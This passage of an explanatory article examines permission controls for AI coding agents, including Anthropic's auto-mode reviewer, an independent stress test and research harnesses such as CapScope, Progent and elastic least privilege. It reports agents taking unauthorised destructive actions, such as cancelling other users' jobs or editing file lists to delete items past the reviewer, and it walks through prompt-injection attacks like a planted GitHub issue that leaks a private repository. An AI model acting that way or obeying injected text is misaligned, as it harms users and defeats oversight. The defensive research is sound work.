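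The gap could arise solely because flagged sessions are not a random sample. If ten sessions in each mode contained serious harm, and the safety systems flagged those ten along with 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto-mode ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many took place overall.

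The people in the two groups probably differed too. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so those who used it had chosen it, perhaps for less sensitive work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake can delete a production database. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show that switching to auto mode would reduce harm for the same person doing the same work.

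### The independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest published test of auto mode, and Anthropic had no part in it. It used 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they could cover, and whether they involved a production system. In a typical request, the user asked the agent to cancel their old job for a certain ticket, when similar jobs belonging to other people were next to it.

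Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second model checked each against a fixed list of items the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%; 95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
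| The 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

Some of the failures came from the rule that project edits need no review. The test environments stored the list of jobs or files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing an item, it sometimes edited the list directly, which had the same effect. In the file-removal tasks, auto mode missed 78 of 84 unauthorised actions, and 49 of the 78 were such edits. The agent made them because the editing tool was available, not to avoid the reviewer. Anthropic still exempts most project edits from review, so auto mode can miss the same kind of action in any project whose files directly control a live system.

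But auto mode also allowed most of the unauthorised actions that the reviewer did check. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer reacts more to signs of a large operation, such as a command with many targets, than to whether the user authorised each target. Their evidence is tentative because task types weren't evenly spread across operation sizes. In tasks on production systems, the reviewer blocked more of the harmful actions but also more of the legitimate ones. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode, a difference of four tasks out of 128.

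The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, so their result isn't an estimate for everyday work. They tested one model in artificial environments, with one run per request, and the reviewer has changed since April. A person checked 50 of the judging model's decisions and agreed with 44. The study also left out prompt injection, so it doesn't directly measure how often auto mode stops an attacker.

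Mistakes about what the user authorised also matter indirectly for prompt injection. An attacker gains much more from an action that looks like part of the job, such as a push to a slightly wrong repository, than from one that looks outrageous. To catch such an action, the reviewer has to identify exactly what the user authorised, and Ji and colleagues found that it often fails to. Anthropic had described the same weakness in March, when it found that the reviewer treated loosely related remarks as consent.

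### The remaining risk

Willison points out that Anthropic's reviewer still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Even a lower miss rate is more serious when an agent can try repeatedly. If an injected agent tries three harmful calls before the limit on consecutive blocks applies, and the attempts are independent, a 7% miss rate, as in Apollo's retest, would let at least one call through about 20% of the time. With the 17% miss rate from March, the chance would be about 43%. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a reviewer that refuses a call once may refuse similar ones for the same reason. But a session can contain up to 20 blocks before the overall limit applies, so the agent may get more than three attempts.

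Reviewers of this kind may be unable to stop some attacks. Willison imagines a project whose instructions tell the agent to install a package before running the tests, and the package steals data. The command looks reasonable because the user asked for the tests and installing packages is a normal part of running them, but the reviewer has no information about what the package does. Willison wrote that he wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against this.

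Willison therefore wants to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Gusto already combines restricted access with automatic review. Its agents reach MCP servers through a proxy that restricts their tools and permissions before auto mode checks a call.

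## Permissions cut to the task and enforced outside the model

An automatic reviewer judges each call after the agent proposes it. A harness can instead determine at the start which calls the user's request requires and refuse all others. In the GitHub demonstration of May 2025, the agent only needed to read one public repository's issues, so a harness could have blocked it from reading private code before it saw the planted issue.

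Several research groups have built harnesses on this idea. The details differ, but they generally work like this:

1. A program derives a list of permissions from the user's request before the agent reads any text that a stranger could have written.
2. The harness stores the list where nothing the model reads or writes can change it.
3. The harness compares every tool call with the list and refuses any call that the list doesn't cover.

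An agent following injected instructions can still attempt a forbidden call, but the call fails. The set *A* of actions that run without approval is reduced to fit each task, and the developer doesn't have to create a new token for each one.

A language model usually writes the list of permissions for a task, because people make their requests in ordinary language. The list may allow too much or too little, but the model writes it after reading only material the user trusts, so an issue planted by an attacker can't influence it.

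### What a harness can limit

Suppose again that the developer has a public repository, "website", and a private one, "billing", and asks the agent to look at the open issues in "website". The harness can limit the agent in four ways. One concerns sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of a job.

| What the harness limits | Example | Effect on the 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent sees | Only the tools for reading issues | The agent has no tool for reading private files or opening a pull request |
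| The arguments of a call | The repository must be "website" | The harness refuses to read "billing" |
| The data a call returns | Only issues from people who can change the repository | The planted issue doesn't reach the agent |
| What a sub-agent inherits | The sub-agent that reads issues can't open pull requests | The sub-agent can't publish anything itself |

Hiding tools is the easiest of these to set up, but it is coarse, because a file-reading tool the agent needs for "website" also works on "billing". *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three software kits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checked whether a particular call, with its actual arguments, was authorised.

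Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that when deciding whether to allow a call, a harness should track who passed which permissions to whom, where the text that prompted the call came from, and where data can flow. A list derived from the user's request handles permissions well but provides little information about how data moves.

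### A test runner that cannot edit source code

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which adds task-level permissions to the open-source coding agent Pi. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests of a login module. The main agent, called the orchestrator, hands the work to sub-agents. A runner executes the tests, and a patcher edits the code.

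Before any agent opens a file, CapScope sends a language model the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a ceiling on what any agent may do during the task. In the example, the ceiling covers reading the project, writing to its source folder, and running two programs that check the code.

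Each agent then gets its own store of permissions. When the orchestrator starts a sub-agent, it requests permissions for it, and CapScope drops any that go beyond the ceiling:

*Σ*(sub-agent) = the requested permissions that some permission in the ceiling covers

The runner gets permission to read and run the tests, but not to write anything. The patcher gets permission to edit the source code. The orchestrator may itself be limited to reading, even though it can pass on write permission.

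Suppose an attacker plants text that appears in the test output. The text leads the runner to request a change to the file that holds the project's signing key, which would let the attacker forge login tokens. A rule against changing sensitive files might not cover this one, because it is ordinary source code in a folder the task has to change. A single permission list for the whole task would allow the change, because the patcher needs to write there. CapScope refuses it because the request comes from the runner.

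This addresses part of Hardy's complaint about the compiler that acted with authority from two sources. The harness identifies which agent made each request, and the agents no longer share one pool of permissions. CapScope still doesn't use capabilities in Hardy's strict sense, because the model names a file and the harness then looks up whether the agent may access it.

### How well CapScope worked

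Bouras and colleagues tested the design on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, a file of instructions for agents, a skill file (a reusable prompt kept in the project), a code comment, or the test output. The instruction was to do something plausible but unnecessary, such as running a utility that came with the project. A marker on the disk showed whether the agent had done it.

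The researchers compared four conditions. In the first, the agents had no restrictions. In the second, a fixed list blocked familiar dangers such as deleting folders or opening files containing secrets. The third used a list written for the task but shared by all the agents, and the fourth used CapScope. Three trials of each combination made 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs, or 75 per condition.

| Condition | Injected action ran | Bug repaired | Average time |
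|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of dangers | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One list for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference, because the injected actions didn't look dangerous. Fitting the list to the task helped somewhat. Giving each agent separate permissions helped much more, without reducing the number of repairs compared with the shared list.

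The logs show that the protection came from the harness. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness let it through in three. The commissioned injection test of Anthropic's auto mode couldn't provide this kind of evidence because the Claude models in that test hardly ever attempted the harmful action.

All three successful attacks came through the agent instruction file, which Pi loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways for an attack to succeed within the ceiling. A sub-agent may receive more access than its job requires, such as a whole folder instead of one file. Or the injected text may influence how the orchestrator describes the job, so that the sub-agent receives the permission the attacker wants. In both cases, the permissions granted below the ceiling depend on a model's judgement.

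CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the code. In two more, the runner found the right fix, but it never reached the patcher. The other three runs had working code at the end but ran out of time. Agents often tried again after being refused, which helps explain why the average run took more than twice as long as one without restrictions. A few very long runs raised the average above the median of 208 seconds.

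With only 75 runs, three successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 11%, even if all the runs were independent. The runs also shared five simple bugs and one model, Qwen3.5-flash. Larger jobs, such as replacing a library throughout a project, would be harder to predict from a list of file names. The researchers apparently used the same planted text in all four conditions, so we don't know how well CapScope would work against an attacker who had studied it.

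CapScope doesn't keep data confidential either. An agent that may read one file and write another can copy text between them, and some search commands can reach outside the folders an agent is supposed to read. Permission to run the tests also lets the project's own code run, with whatever access the machine gives it. Bouras and colleagues therefore consider a sandbox necessary as well.

### When the task changes after it has started

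A frozen list of permissions works best when the request specifies what has to be done. "Fix the bug described in this issue" doesn't specify that, so the agent has to read a stranger's text to find out which files are involved. The harness must then either block legitimate work or let that text influence the permissions.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change during the task. Each rule names a tool and its permitted arguments. A model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes new ones whenever a tool returns information. An SMT solver, a conventional program that can settle logical questions of this kind with certainty, then compares the new rules with the old ones.

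Progent uses a solver to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the current rules forbid. If they would, the update needs approval; otherwise Progent applies it at once. An injected instruction might fool the model that writes the rules into adding permissions, but the solver would still detect the addition.

Suppose an issue in "website" turns out to concern code in "billing". Progent would ask before adding permission to read "billing", and the developer could consider that one question instead of approving every call. In Shi and colleagues' main test, only 6% of permission updates were expansions. But the developer has to judge these correctly, and the expansion that a real bug requires may look exactly like the one an attacker wants.

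They tested Progent on two collections of tasks with planted instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent.

| Test | Attack success rate without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On AgentDojo, Progent also did better than a defence that only hid the tools a task didn't need. Hiding tools either removed a tool the agent needed or left it available to the attacker too.

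The 1.0% is impressive, but it doesn't test the approval step, because the researchers had set Progent to accept every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's warnings therefore stopped nothing. The rate was low because the model writing the rules seldom added what the attacker needed, and an attacker who targeted that model might succeed more often. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, but that result depends on careful reading, which people rarely keep up over a day of prompts.

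Progent prevents fewer attacks when the model already resists most of them. Claude Sonnet 4, which is now an old model, followed the injected instructions 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% of the time with it. The tasks in AgentDojo involve banking, Slack, travel and office work, and need only a few well-defined tools. Rules about arguments are much harder to write for a coding agent's shell, because one command can start a program that does many other things.

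A user can add Progent to a finished product by routing its MCP servers through a proxy, but the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent, which in a coding agent often include the shell and the file-editing tools. A developer can cover these by building Progent into the agent's own code.

### Finding the smallest set of permissions

A program has to calculate which permissions a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) arranges permissions in a hierarchy, in which a broad permission includes narrower ones. GitHub's "repo" scope, for example, includes everything that "public_repo" allows. MiniScope uses an optimisation program to find the smallest set of permissions that covers the tool calls a task requires, and shows the user a choice of fixed options similar to those on a phone. Software that doesn't rely on a model then enforces the result.

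A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. If an agent has to find out who last worked on a feature, it could read either the code's history or the list of merged pull requests. Either permission would be enough, and neither includes the other. MiniScope chooses between such alternatives by assigning them weights, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the lowest-weight answer is unique. The calculation can't determine whether reading history is more or less sensitive than reading pull requests, so somebody has to decide.

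Leaving the choice to the agent works badly even when the right choice is clear. In ToolPrivBench, the benchmark of 544 scenarios mentioned earlier, agents often chose a more powerful tool than they needed. The benchmark sorts tools into five levels of privilege and excludes scenarios in which the difference between the tools is ambiguous, so a person could readily see which tool was less powerful. It doesn't measure how often an attacker would benefit, but an agent that habitually picks the more powerful tool can't be relied on to limit its own permissions.

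Excess permissions also occur in skills, the packages of instructions and code that developers download to teach an agent a procedure. *SkillScope* (2026) identified 6,590 over-privileged skills among 68,312, or about 10%. The count is approximate because its automated checks occasionally make mistakes. When the researchers restricted skills to the user's task, actions beyond that task fell by 89%.

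### Rules about combinations

Two permitted calls can be harmless separately but dangerous together. If the developer's request requires both "website" and "billing", the list of permitted calls might include every call in the 2025 attack. Rules about combinations block a call based on what else the agent has done or can do.

Invariant Labs proposed the simplest of these after its demonstration. Under its rule, the harness compares the repository named in each call with the one named in earlier calls, and stops the agent if they differ. This is easy to enforce, but it doesn't distinguish between public and private repositories, so it also stops an agent from using one public project as a reference while working on another.

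Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three kinds of access: private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Willison described the danger but didn't specify a mechanism for preventing the combination. In October 2025, Meta published a similar principle called the Agents Rule of Two. As Parkinson and colleagues apply it, an agent may have any two of the following in one session, but not all three: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that is external or can change something.

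The table shows what each rule would do if the agent started with access to only the public issues and had to obtain every other permission as it worked. It treats the trifecta as if a harness enforced it.

| What the agent tries to do | One repository per session | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an issue in "website", then code in "billing" | Refuses to read "billing" | Allows both | Allows both |
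| Then publish a pull request in "website" | The agent has no private text to publish | Refuses the pull request | Refuses the pull request |
| Read both, then delete a branch in "billing" | Refuses to read "billing" | Allows the deletion | Refuses the deletion |
| Read an issue in "website", then delete a branch there | Allows both | Allows both | Allows both |

If the agent can open pull requests from the start, as it could in the 2025 demonstration, the block comes earlier. The agent already has untrusted input and a way to send data out, so both the trifecta and the Rule of Two would stop it from reading "billing" at all. This is safer because private text never reaches a model that a stranger may have manipulated.

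None of the rules protects the branch in the last row, because deleting it takes only untrusted input and the ability to change something, and many ordinary coding tasks require both. A rule about combinations has to be paired with a limit on individual actions, such as a ban on deleting branches.

The harness must also record what the agent has read. Withdrawing access to "billing" before allowing a pull request would still leave the private text in the model's input. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make the properties "sticky", so that a session that has touched sensitive data is treated as holding it until someone clears the agent's entire memory. This tracking is crude. It can block a pull request that contains nothing private, and it misses text that the agent has passed to an unrelated program.

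### Elastic least privilege

An agent can keep permissions it no longer needs even when each call is checked correctly. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from deciding whether each call is authorised. If a developer allows an agent to push code for one repair, the agent may still be able to push an hour later, when it is reading issues filed by strangers.

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a remedy called elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a few permanent permissions and can temporarily lease others from a range its owner has approved. Each lease has a time limit and uses up a budget at a rate that depends on how powerful the permission is and how close the session has come to a forbidden combination. When the lease ends or the budget runs out, the service that issued the permission revokes it, regardless of what the model does.

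The multiplier for a forbidden combination is

*s* = 1/(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of the combination that the session already has, including the permission it is asking for. With the Rule of Two as the forbidden combination, there are three properties.

| Properties in the session | *p* | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Untrusted input | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Untrusted input and sensitive data | 2/3 | 3 |
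| All three | 1 | The request is impossible at any price |

In the worked example, reading a repository has a weight of 1 and writing to it a weight of 3. An agent that has access to public issues and requests read access to a public repository uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. If it also requests write access, the session gains an external channel and the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 3, so both permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent can see these rates before it chooses. If it first reads the code to find the fault, requests write access only for the repair and then gives it back, it uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it requests both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

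Repeated requests cost even more. In the example, a planted issue then leads the agent to request one private repository after another. It obtains eight before the ninth costs too much. The owner then receives a single prompt about 22 private repositories during what was supposed to be a summary of public issues, which is much more informative than 22 separate prompts.

In the example, the ban on the full combination prevented the leak by blocking the pull request regardless of the budget. The budget alone wouldn't have kept the eight repositories secret, because the agent had access to each for 11 to 18 minutes and copying a file takes seconds. The multiplier is meant to encourage the agent to choose plans that use less of the budget and to make unusual behaviour exhaust it sooner, but it adds no guarantee of its own.

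This proposal is untested. The figures come from a short simulation that used illustrative numbers and no language model. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that agents might ignore the prices, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop the agent from working.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent has no other way to reach its resources, such as a login stored by GitHub's command-line tool. The labels must also be correct. If someone marks a tool that can post messages as having no external channel, the system will allow the combination it is meant to forbid.

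### What current products lack

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals, published between 2024 and 2026, for letting users set an agent's permissions. Twelve tried to reduce the work for the user, for instance by predicting permissions from the request. Eleven used mathematically precise rules, and twelve enforced their rules without relying on a model's judgement. No proposal fully achieved all three.

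The five commercial agents tested were further from having permissions cut to the task and enforced outside the model. Four of them relied at least partly on asking the user about individual actions. When they didn't ask, they tended to let a model decide, with little explanation and few ways to adjust it. The Claude chatbot did infer from a request that it could create an email draft, which resembles permissions derived from the task. But the user couldn't see a list of what Claude had inferred, correct it, or turn the inference off.

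Of the five, only OpenAI's Codex is a coding agent. Michael and Roesner found its automatic review easier to understand than Claude's, because a visible setting controls it. But the setting applies to every tool in the session, so a developer can't have a model review shell commands while personally approving pull requests. Codex's saved command rules aren't tied to a particular task.

Products usually let users alter or withdraw a permission later. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly do, and two of those, including MiniScope, allow it only between sessions. Products are inconsistent, though. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened.

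None of the 21 proposals came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct. A mistake in that code could let through calls that the rules forbid. Michael and Roesner think a proof is worth attempting because the code is a small part of an agent and can be checked separately from the model.
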